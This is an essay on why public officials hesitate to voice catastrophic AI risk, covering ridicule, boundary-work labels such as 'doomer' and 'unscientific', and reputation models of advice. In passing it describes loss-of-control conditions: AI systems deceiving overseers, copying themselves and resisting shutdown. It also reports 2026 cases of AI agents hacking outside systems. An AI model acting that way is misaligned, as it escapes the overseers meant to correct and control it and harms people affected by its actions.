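# How fear of seeming fringe shapes which AI risks officials raise

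## Officials and the risk of sounding foolish about AI

Governments worry about many harms from artificial intelligence, but officials talk about some far more readily than others. A minister can warn the public about AI-written scam emails and expect agreement. It has been much harder for officials to say that AI might kill everyone, partly because they may look foolish.

A much-cited example comes from the White House press briefing of 30 March 2023. The day before, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their biggest experiments. According to the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles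 from the previous October covering safety, civil rights and civil liberties. Doocy then cited an expert's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good. She and the reporters laughed. When he pressed her on whether the idea was crazy, she said there was a comprehensive process in place. He then asked whether President Joe Biden feared that AI could become self-aware. She answered that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously", and there was more laughter about how dramatic Doocy was being. The next reporter introduced a question about an American detained by Russia as "a little more serious topic".

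The expert Doocy cited was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes his full sentence, in which he wrote that the most likely result of building "a superhumanly smart AI" under anything like present circumstances is that everyone dies. Doocy left out that the AI would be superhumanly smart, which is central to the argument.

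A transcript can't show what Jean-Pierre privately thought about the danger, and her laugh is weak evidence of it, because Doocy had phrased the question as a joke and the room laughed before she did. Two days later, Asher (2023) still put the laugh in the headline of a story for the *Independent*, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. The AI researcher David Krueger began his *New Scientist* comment piece, *Facing AI extinction*, with the laugh. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by September 2026 dozens of members of Congress were demanding urgent action on the same danger, after staff at the AI company Anthropic warned that the technology could end humanity.

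### Which officials, and which risks

An official is anyone who holds or works for public office, including legislators and their staff, ministers, civil servants, military and intelligence officers, and people who work for international bodies. Scientists and company employees are not officials, although officials get much of what they know about AI from them. Officials answer to different people. A senator needs votes, a civil servant needs a minister's trust, and a press secretary has to say what the president would want said, so Jean-Pierre could hardly have offered a personal view on extinction even if she had one.

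The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a team under the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, is a good inventory of AI risks. Some of the harms it covers already have victims. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and deepfakes (AI-made pictures, video or audio that pass for real), including fake intimate images of real people. Criminal gangs and attackers with links to governments use AI to break into computers, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The 2025 edition also covered bias, where an AI system treats some groups of people unfairly, but Bengio's team dropped it from the 2026 edition because they had narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI capability. An official who raises any of these risks can point to existing cases, so the audience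 doesn't have to imagine anything new.

Experts do not agree about loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. Bengio's team described three conditions that a severe case would require. The systems would need abilities such as deceiving their overseers, carrying out long plans and copying themselves to new machines. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, either because somebody instructed them to or because training had given them goals that nobody intended. And people would have to deploy them with enough access to do harm, for example in a power grid or a cloud computing platform. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never acquire the abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem first.

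In February 2026 the team concluded, from evidence published before December 2025, that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. By September 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) was reporting that AI agents had gone rogue and hacked outside systems. These cases are far from humanity losing control, but they make the February conclusion look dated.

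"Catastrophic AI risk" is a wider term for the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It may well include a plague that terrorists engineer with an AI system's advice, even if nobody loses control of the AI, but it doesn't include a case where engineers lose control of a system for a week and then regain it. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

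The plague case also suggests that severity alone does not make a subject embarrassing. An official can discuss an AI-assisted pandemic in the language of biodefence, which governments have used for decades, and will probably not be laughed at. The part about AI seems to draw the ridicule.

That part often includes another term, superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky had superintelligence in mind in 2023.

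Some of this vocabulary now appears in rules and bills, with different meanings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent. *California SB 53* (2025), a law for large AI developers, defines a risk as "catastrophic" if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model evading its developer's control is one of the listed causes. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence outright, but its definition includes systems that "match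 or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than Bostrom's. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The loose wording is convenient for an official whose opinion might sound foolish. In a hearing, one California regulator can use "catastrophic risk" to mean 51 injured people while another uses it to mean human extinction, and the audience will not know which one they mean unless somebody asks.

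### Fringe to whom

A claim is fringe when an audience that matters to the speaker treats it as something a serious person wouldn't say. Whether a claim is fringe doesn't depend on its truth or the strength of the evidence for it. The label also means little without a specified audience and date.

Officials can face audiences with very different views of AI risk. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote under his own name that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about destroying humanity, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Michael's remark should be discounted somewhat, since he had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations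 with Anthropic and the two sides were in court. Still, a civil servant could easily spend a morning with people like Hubinger, who discuss extinction as an ordinary work topic, and the afternoon with a boss who thinks like Michael. She would be sensible to describe the same facts differently to each.

AI researchers, too, have been reluctant to voice worries about AI. According to Krueger, most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded by 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing. He says they dismissed outsiders' warnings as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* as saying that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. So people in Hubinger's own profession had recently kept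 quiet about the view he could post in 2026.

As late as July 2025, Brookings, a think tank in Washington, described policymakers as inclined to dismiss existential concerns as "overblown and speculative", and noted that they had moved away from the subject at that year's AI summit in Paris. Brookings approved because it thought more urgent harms should come first. Officials could reasonably drop the subject for that reason without fearing ridicule, but an outside observer would have trouble telling the two motives apart.

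### What the speaker stands to lose

Raising a subject can damage a speaker's reputation and lose them credibility, access, promotion or votes. Officials rarely describe this, but the senior Democrat on a congressional committee did so to Solender in September 2026, saying that anyone who had come forward with extreme predictions about AI "usually undermines their credibility". This is direct testimony that people who talk about extinction may lose standing with a lawmaker whose time and goodwill others in Washington need.

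The lawmaker would only express this scepticism anonymously, which is a little odd if scepticism was the safe position. Dozens of colleagues were calling for urgent action that week, so sceptics may also have begun to have something to lose by speaking publicly. One anonymous remark is only weak evidence of this.

PauseAI's campaigners describe two ways that speaking up about AI risk can embarrass a politician. People may think the politician is crazy, or the politician may get a technical point wrong in public, because the arguments are complicated and most politicians have had no reason to learn them. A good briefing would protect against technical mistakes but do very little to stop people thinking the politician is crazy. The campaigners also argue that each person who sees someone laughed at becomes less willing to speak up, and they give the White House laugh as an example. They want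 officials to speak up and offer no interviews or figures, so their account is best taken as a plausible sketch.

### A risk that makes other risks worse

Researchers worried about this kind of silence before most officials had any view on the matter. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) laid out a research agenda for avoiding human extinction from AI. They listed ways somebody might release an AI system that is both too powerful to stop and at odds with human survival, then social conditions that make such a release more likely. Those conditions include reckless races between developers, the economic displacement of people by machines, and a general weakening of human abilities. The last condition is what they called discourse impairment, in which people and institutions fail to assess and deal with the danger together because they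 have trouble talking about it.

AI risk could become hard to discuss seriously in several ways. Too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable could make the whole subject seem inflammatory, as with the boy who cried wolf. The subject could become tied to political parties, as climate change has. Researchers could start to treat information about it as too dangerous to share. And it could remind people so strongly of films and novels that they take it less seriously than it deserves.

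Only some of the reluctance to raise AI risks comes from fear of looking foolish. A researcher who keeps quiet because the details could help someone build a dangerous system is being careful. Avoiding the subject because of its link with science fiction is purely a matter of embarrassment, and Critch and Krueger wrote in their preface that this link had already deterred some academics. The cry-wolf problem involves both motives, because the person harmed by a false alarm may not be the one who raised it.

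Critch and Krueger wanted someone to track whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying honestly, to each other and to the public, what they think AI might do. They said they had no technical research to offer on this and left it to social scientists. Their concern was with researchers, but the argument also applies to officials, arguably with more force, since officials are the ones who would have to act.

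### The silences that count

Some AI risks may go unmentioned because officials who believe in them worry about how they would look. Identifying these risks requires evidence that an official believes in the risk, leaves it out or waters it down in public, and does so because of the reaction he or she expects.

Most of the obvious examples don't clearly show an official keeping quiet about an AI risk for fear of embarrassment. Nobody knows whether Jean-Pierre believed in the risk. The anonymous lawmaker told Solender that the Anthropic warning was simply wrong and that having committee staff study AI at length would be a waste, and neither of these reasons for silence has anything to do with embarrassment. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that mentioned labour markets, human autonomy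 and the concentration of power, but not loss of control, which has its own section in the report. Perhaps he found it embarrassing, or thought it unlikely, or had only a page to write and a summit to host, and cared more about fair access to AI for poorer countries, which he did write about.

Motive is the hardest part to establish. Officials who keep quiet about an AI risk to avoid looking foolish will seldom say so, so researchers have to rely on anonymous interviews, former officials, and differences between what the same person says in closed meetings and in public.

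## How a risk gets classed as unscientific

Officials usually learn from other people, often scientists, which subjects will make them look foolish. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) used the term boundary-work for the arguments and labels people use to mark some claims or claimants as scientific and others as not. Much of the public argument about AI and extinction since 2023 is boundary-work, although the people using the labels often had real objections too.

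### Where the idea comes from

Scholars had tried since the nineteenth century to say what separates science from everything else. Auguste Comte proposed reasoning and observation. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that some observation could in principle prove a theory wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton proposed norms for scientists, such as organised scepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars thought these tests had failed, because plenty of non-scientific work passes them and some scientists don't. Yet people draw the line every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. Instead of looking for the true line, Gieryn studied how scientists draw it in public when they want something.

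John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist, wanted public money and school places for science, and the Church and the engineers were both obstacles. Against the Church, he described science as practical and empirical. He encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital while somebody tracked the death rate, though nobody ever ran it. That approach was less effective against engineers, who had built the railways and telegraphs with little obvious help from scientists. Against them, he described science as theoretical and pure, worth studying for the same reasons as Homer. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but the sociologist Thomas Gieryn didn't think Tyndall was lying, because science really is both practical and theoretical. Tyndall emphasized whichever quality helped against the opponent he was facing.

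The case most like the AI dispute is phrenology, the practice of reading character from bumps on the skull. The public regarded George Combe, its leading champion in Edinburgh, as a proper scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists complained that his religious and political aims spoiled his judgement, that his theories were too vague to test, and that he appealed to the public because no anatomist would stake a reputation on them. Combe replied that the experts had already shown their contempt and so couldn't judge him fairly, and he compared himself to Galileo. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenology section. The anatomists had the better argument about skulls, but they also had jobs and authority to protect.

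In Gieryn's last case, which was recent when he wrote, the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from open American science. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optics conference in San Diego. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences answered that university research was "basic", that very little of military use had leaked from it, and that the government should leave it alone. In the same report the panel reminded legislators that basic research was the foundation of the country's military technology and hinted that it needed more money.

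Gieryn concluded that scientists use boundary-work in three ways. They use it to expand into areas that another profession holds, as Tyndall did. They use it to push out rivals with words such as "pseudo" or "amateur", which he called monopolization and later writers usually call expulsion. They also use it to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences, as the Academy's panel did. His later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, examined more disputes, including cold fusion and organic farming, and still found no stable criteria for what counts as science. A claim can be bad, but since nobody has a reliable test for "unscientific", anyone who uses the word should still give reasons.

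### Why regulators inherit the lines

Regulators can't stay out of these disputes, because they need science to justify what they do. Sheila Jasanoff's *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (1987) describes how American rules on cancer-causing chemicals usually develop. An agency proposes a rule, opponents challenge the science behind it, and the agency has to rebuild a scientific rationale that looks plausible. Scientists, officials and interest groups argue about which parts of the question are "science" and which are "policy", because the answer settles who decides each part.

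*Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) begins with the Environmental Protection Agency's creation. President Nixon set it up in 1970 to clean up pollution people could see. Congress soon wanted it to prevent harm that hadn't happened yet, and in 1976 a federal court agreed that agencies need not wait for "95% certainties". The EPA therefore had to judge chemicals before anyone could count the deaths, using animal tests and assumptions about what a tumour in a rat means for a person. It listed seven assumptions when it banned uses of DDT in 1972 and seventeen by 1975, and in 1985 the White House science office listed thirty-one. Each one gave manufacturers something new to attack. The insults sound familiar today too. In 1984 the writer Edith Efron accused "apocalyptic" scientists at the National Cancer Institute of capturing the minds of regulators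 and the public.

The EPA learned to use outside scientists to shield itself from criticism, but it took several tries to find suitable ones. It first asked Umberto Saffiotti of the National Cancer Institute to refine its principles, but he seemed too partisan in favor of regulation to convince doubters. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) describes a more successful case, in which the Food and Drug Administration commissioned an expert panel on sulfites, food preservatives that can kill some asthmatics. The panel drafted a recommendation for warning labels, held a public meeting, and then decided that labels wouldn't protect people well enough. The agency banned sulfites from some foods and met no serious opposition, although the evidence was far from conclusive.

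Officials who depend on scientists for credibility will probably also adopt their view of who is respectable. If eminent scientists treat loss of control over AI as a fantasy, an agency that raises the risk can't cite them in its defence, whatever its own staff believe. The scientific case is also harder to make than it was for the carcinogens, because the nearest thing to an animal test is an experiment on how today's AI systems behave, and experts disagree about how far the results apply to stronger ones.

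### What the labels do

When Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, spoke publicly about its dangers in May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute warned readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". Although Hinton is an expert, calling his claim science fiction treats it as entertainment, which people don't check for evidence, and an official who repeats it looks unable to tell fiction from fact. On The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, a group of researchers used a milder label, calling AI that beats humans at every task "an even more speculative concept" than human-level AI. That is a statement about evidence, so a reader can ask whether it is still true.

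The next label, "unfalsifiable", comes from Popper's criterion for science. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in a June 2023 essay, asking what finding would count against the AI-risk hypothesis. The charge is damaging because it excuses the audience from looking at any evidence. Francis Jeffrey had the same complaint about phrenology, which he thought "may often escape from direct refutation". The charge is half right about AI, because nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will kill everyone. But researchers can now test several steps of the argument, such as whether AI systems deceive their overseers or resist shutdown. The charge is fair against a person who can't name a result that would make him worry less, and it would be equally fair against somebody who insists that people will always be able to switch AI off.

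In July 2023 the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly cited the line in their reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Having degrees doesn't protect someone from this label, since devout people can have degrees too. The label is especially awkward in government because it implies that the person would put faith before evidence.

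The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the charge more specific. They grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and has put a lot of money into preventing extinction) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that some critics trace all worries about AI getting out of control to this ideology, and the ideology in turn to eugenics. An argument's origin can't show that it is false, but it does affect how much weight to give agreement, because ten people who took the same argument from the same online forum are weaker evidence than ten who reached it separately.

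"Doomer" is the loosest of the labels. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) mentions it as the counterpart of "boomer", the label for optimists. The word treats an estimate of risk as a personality trait. It covers both someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and wants better testing and someone who puts it at 99 percent and wants a worldwide ban. A cautious official who gets the label can end up answering for the views of the most extreme person who shares it.

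Calling a warning about AI "industry hype" questions the motive behind it, implying that the person giving it is either selling AI or has fallen for the sales pitch. Gebru argued in June 2023 that the people calling AI an existential threat were often the same people pouring money into AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that talk of extinction drives investment and found none. Money for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. The paper adds that executives in dangerous industries, such as tobacco, have usually played the dangers down. Risto Uuk is not neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The tobacco comparison still seems sound, but it doesn't rule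 out that a particular AI executive is exaggerating the danger to attract investment.

### Nature's editorial and Huw Price's reply

In June 2023 *Nature*, probably the world's most prestigious scientific journal, published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," it said, and it contrasted them with "serious discussion about actual risks". From this wording, readers can infer that existential risks are not real and that discussing them is not serious, without any argument about how probable those risks are.

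The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine pushed countries into a race to build it, helped technology firms attract money and resist regulation, and let a narrow group of executives and technologists run the debate while others were left out. All three arguments concern the effects of talking about extinction, so they have no bearing on whether it could happen.

Price and Connelly replied within a month, and Price developed the reply on his own in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. If looking into a danger costs C and the disaster would cost L, looking into it is worthwhile whenever the probability is above C divided by L, so a larger L lowers the threshold. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled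 engineers who had warned about its rubber seals in cold weather. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. With eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

But anybody could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster, an objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts this in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. Surveys of AI researchers support him on the probabilities. His argument therefore depends on which experts to believe, and here he does some boundary-work himself. He and Connelly say of the worried scientists that "these are not fringe figures", and Price adds that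 one of them, Stuart Russell, gave the BBC's Reith Lectures. He also says *Nature*'s editors cannot have had the expertise to dismiss the danger, which is much what the anatomists could have said about Combe's audiences.

His reply is strongest as an objection to the word "fearmongering". An editor can't responsibly dismiss a possible extinction without saying how unlikely it is, and *Nature*'s editors didn't say. The reply is weaker on what to do next, since a low bar for taking a danger seriously doesn't determine how many staff a minister should assign to it.

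### Objections that survive without the label

Bristow and colleagues collected several objections to extinction warnings that don't rely on name-calling. Critics say that the worried researchers don't explain how AI would kill people, put numbers on disasters without evidence, and rely on a poor analogy with nuclear weapons. They complain that the field recruits from a few elite universities and similar backgrounds, so it overlooks harms to minorities, and that it has been good at placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. They also cite a made-up story about an AI that tried to eliminate its human operator. The story came from an American official, an Air Force colonel, who later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, which gave people some reason to laugh at the next such story.

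Critics argue that concern about extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. Swoboda and colleagues judge this claim largely unsupported. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs are real, because removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Their evidence shows that attention to present harms held up, but not how much there would have been without the competition. An agency with thirty people to assign may well have to choose between present harms and extinction risk.

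Swoboda and colleagues also examined two less-noticed arguments. Some sceptics say AI is dangerous only when combined with human stupidity or malice, so governments could deal with those and ignore superintelligence. But officials would need to study the disasters to learn which human mistakes lead to them. Other sceptics say people will have many chances to stop before an AI could kill everyone, since it would depend on humans for power and chips until somebody automated the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues think this underrates what a superintelligence could do by persuasion or by making money, though they agree that people will have chances to stop before anyone builds one. The 2023 pause letter was a proposal to use one of those chances.

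The disagreement on both points is ordinary. Someone could change their mind about either after learning more about how fast AI is improving or how easily it manipulates people.

### The dispute at NIST

Early in 2024 the argument extended to hiring at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that sets technical standards. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute, and Paul Christiano was expected to get a senior post there. Christiano had helped develop a now standard method of training AI systems on human feedback while at OpenAI, and had then founded a non-profit to study how to keep AI under control. He had also said publicly that he thought the chance of disaster was substantial.

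In March the technology site VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign because they feared Paul Christiano's links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him anyway in April, and Ars Technica called him an "AI doomer" in its headline.

The staff had reason to protect NIST's reputation for neutrality, because that is why companies follow its standards. They could reasonably have asked any incoming official who had funded his work and whether he would judge AI companies he knew. But according to the report, they objected to the movement he belonged to. He could have answered questions about funding by publishing his accounts, but there was very little he could do about his membership in a movement except renounce his friends. Saffiotti had been in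 a similar position at the EPA fifty years earlier. He was a qualified scientist, but his known opinion of the danger made him less useful as a judge of it.

Nobody at NIST objected by name, so it is hard to say how many people there objected. Any colleagues who shared Christiano's worries would have had reason not to mention them in their next job interview.

### The worried side draws lines too

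People who fear an AI catastrophe have their own terms for excluding critics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) separates "AI Risk Denialism", the view that the danger doesn't exist, from the more respectable "AI Risk Skepticism", which accepts the danger but doubts its size. Someone who has examined the evidence and found no danger is therefore a denialist, a word most readers will know from climate change or the Holocaust. *AI Risk Skepticism* then sorts critics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presumes they are wrong before the reader has seen them. The replies to individual arguments are often reasonable, for example that safety methods may take longer to develop than AI itself.

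Bristow and colleagues report that others on this side have dismissed concern about biased AI as a struggle over status, or as "pet issues". Some gloated when newspapers took up extinction, while some researchers who had raised present harms suffered professionally. An official who brings up racial bias at a meeting of people worried about extinction may be politely dismissed, just as an official worried about extinction is elsewhere. Many researchers have refused to choose between the two concerns. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that worry about doomsday was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

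### Telling a label from an argument

An outsider can list what the two sides of an ordinary disagreement dispute. Koçak and colleagues used AI language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show, said about AI, and then compared the optimists' reasoning with the pessimists'. On extinction, 82% of the opposed pairs of conclusions flatly contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs. Even so, the two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covered a single podcast whose guests had hours to explain themselves, so it shows disagreement under favorable conditions.

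A fair test for other criticisms is to delete the label and see what remains. Without "fearmongering," *Nature*'s editorial still contains its claims about an international race and a narrow debate. Nothing remains of the *Washington Post* quotation without "religion," unless someone adds the point about people copying their opinions from each other. A second test is whether the person criticized could answer with evidence. A researcher told that her scenario has no mechanism can describe one, but if she is called a doomer, she can only deny it.

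It also helps to check whether the speaker applies the same standard throughout. Tyndall changed his definition of science when he changed opponents. Somebody who calls extinction too speculative to discuss but promises that AI will cure most diseases is also changing standards. Asking who profits is less useful, because nearly everyone in this dispute, including the people who are right, has a job or a reputation at stake.

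The label "unscientific" is sometimes deserved. The phrenologist George Combe claimed that the cerebellum controlled sexual appetite and was larger in men. When the philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite, Combe kept the theory and announced that phrenology had only ever been an "estimative" science. After that, "pseudo-science" fairly described how he treated evidence. A forecaster of AI catastrophe would deserve the word for responding the same way to a failed prediction, and so would a sceptic who listed things AI could never do and quietly removed each one when AI did it.

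## How an official weighs speaking against silence

An official who privately thinks AI could kill a great many people has usually seen how others with that worry are labeled, and has to decide whether to voice it. Economists and sociologists have modeled similar choices by policy advisers, fund managers and people in crowds. Their models weren't made with AI in mind, but they show how sensible people can end up silent, and they imply different ways to end that silence.

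### What goes into the decision

The official starts with a belief about the danger, usually second-hand. She then has to guess whether anyone would act on a warning, how much ridicule it would bring her, and when the credit or blame would arrive.

An official who cared only about saving lives would find the choice easy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and that speaking up has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it. With eight billion people alive, speaking up would save an expected 800 lives, and most people would put up with being laughed at for that.

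So a silent official must differ from this one in some way. She may think the danger is far smaller. She may think a speech would change nothing, or would do harm by giving opponents something to mock. She may be saving her credibility for a moment when it counts. That motive is public-spirited, but it is very hard to tell from careerism, sometimes even for her.

Ridicule harms an official who raises a risk and also makes listeners less likely to act on her warning. How much it harms her depends on what she wants from public life. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) argue that officeholders dodge blame because it would set back the goals they pursue in public office. A minister about to retire has much less to lose than a civil servant of 35 with decades of promotion boards ahead of her.

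### When the blame arrives

Political scientists have long thought that politicians fear blame more than they want credit. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) traces this to voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. It lists tactics for avoiding blame, such as keeping an awkward issue off the agenda, passing it to somebody else, finding a scapegoat, and jumping on the bandwagon once a position is popular. An official with private worries about AI could use most of these without lying. She could leave the risk of losing control of AI out of a speech, or ask an expert panel to look into it.

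Weaver's *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013) adds that negative messages about opponents now dominate American policymaking as well as elections, because people pay more attention to negative messages. A clip of a senator predicting the end of the world would make a good attack advertisement. Weaver's theory is mostly about unpopular decisions, though, so it applies only loosely to warnings, which are predictions. It also leaves out the time predictions take to come true.

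In another invented case, an official will be in post for four years and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster in the next twenty, spread evenly. The chance that it happens while she is in post is about 2 percent, so if she warns about it, she has a 98 percent chance of leaving office without having been proved right. Critics can call her warning a false alarm after a year, as they have with pandemic alarms that came to nothing, but nobody can call it correct until the disaster happens. If it happens in year twelve, a journalist may find her speech, but that will be too late to help her get promoted.

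Two features of AI make speaking up even less rewarding for an official. If governments act on her warning and prevent the disaster, the result looks the same as a false alarm. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to give her credit.

Civil servants may get no credit for a warning even if it proves right while they are still in post. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who gave elected officials data on how public bodies had performed. The data made the officials more willing to hold managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. The research concerned routine performance, so applying it to warnings requires some extrapolation, though probably not much.

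Officials can also be blamed for staying silent. Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, observed that every risk has blame attached, and a government that missed a catastrophe would face an inquiry unless the catastrophe left nobody to hold one. But an inquiry would spread the blame over everyone who had said nothing, whereas ridicule falls on one named person. In Britain, the minister might escape blame altogether. Hinterleitner (2020), in *Blame Games in the UK*, found that ministers are usually in office only briefly and are not personally responsible for the controversies they face, so opponents have trouble forcing them out.

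This calculation depends on how soon the official expects trouble. If she thinks the same 10 percent risk falls entirely within her four years, she can no longer count on having left office before the harm occurs. Silence therefore becomes riskier for her as forecasts get shorter. It is also riskier when harms arrive quickly, such as AI agents breaking into computer systems, which had already happened by 2026.

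### How silence makes speakers look suspicious

When an official talks in public about AI killing everyone, the audience has to guess what sort of person would raise the subject. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 10 percent of officials are cranks who will believe almost any alarming story, and the other 90 percent are sound. Half of the cranks raise the subject in public, but only 5 percent of the sound officials do, because the rest are afraid of looking like cranks.

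Suppose 100 of 1,000 officials are cranks, and 50 of the cranks and 45 of the sound officials speak up about an AI risk. A listener who knows nothing else about a speaker should put the chance that he is a crank at 50 in 95, or 53 percent. If half of the sound officials spoke up, there would be 450 of them alongside the 50 cranks, and the chance would fall to 10 percent, the same as for an official picked at random.

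The listener reasons correctly in both cases. By keeping quiet, sound officials create the stigma that makes silence sensible. Fewer than half of them would need to speak to change this, since the chance that a speaker is a crank drops to 36 percent if a tenth of the sound officials speak and to 22 percent if a fifth do. But no official can change it alone, because one more sound speaker only lowers the chance from 50 in 95 to 50 in 96. Silence also brings a small benefit, since the chance that a silent official is a crank is under 6 percent.

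The example assumes a listener who knows nothing else about the speaker. In practice audiences know something about a speaker's record, and they will think a general who calmly describes test results is less than 53 percent likely to be a crank. The result also depends heavily on how common people think cranks are. If only 1 percent of officials were cranks and nothing else changed, a speaker would have a 9 percent chance of being one. So an exaggerated idea of how many cranks work in government would be enough to keep sound officials quiet.

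Morris (2001) develops this problem more fully in *Political Correctness*. His main example is a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on everything else. So she may recommend the policy anyway, and since the policymaker knows she has this motive, he learns little from her recommendation.

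In the model, a question has two equally likely answers, 0 and 1. An adviser gets a hint that is right with a probability above one half but below one. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad adviser always wants the decision pushed towards 1. The decision maker hears the advice, acts, learns the true answer and revises his opinion of the adviser, and then they face a second question. Applied to AI, 1 means "the danger is serious" and the bad adviser is an alarmist who would say so whatever the evidence.

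Whenever the advice carries any information, alarmists say "serious" more often than good advisers do. It follows that saying "serious" lowers an adviser's reputation even if it proves correct. Morris gives the formula. Write λ for the chance, before she speaks, that the adviser is good, γ for the chance that a hint is right, and ν for the chance that an alarmist raises the alarm after a reassuring hint. An adviser who truthfully says "serious" and turns out to be right then has a reputation of

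λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν]).

Suppose λ is 90 percent, γ is 75 percent, and alarmists always raise the alarm, so ν is 1. Raising the alarm lowers her reputation from 90 to 87 percent if she was right and to 69 percent if she was wrong. Saying "not serious" raises it to 100 percent, because these alarmists never say that.

A good adviser with an alarming hint therefore has to choose between helping with the present decision and keeping her influence over later ones. If the later decisions matter enough, no information gets through. Each good adviser who switches to "not serious" makes "serious" more damaging to the reputation of anyone who still says it, and makes "not serious" less informative, until listeners learn nothing from either answer. This can happen even if advisers care about their reputations only because they want to be useful later.

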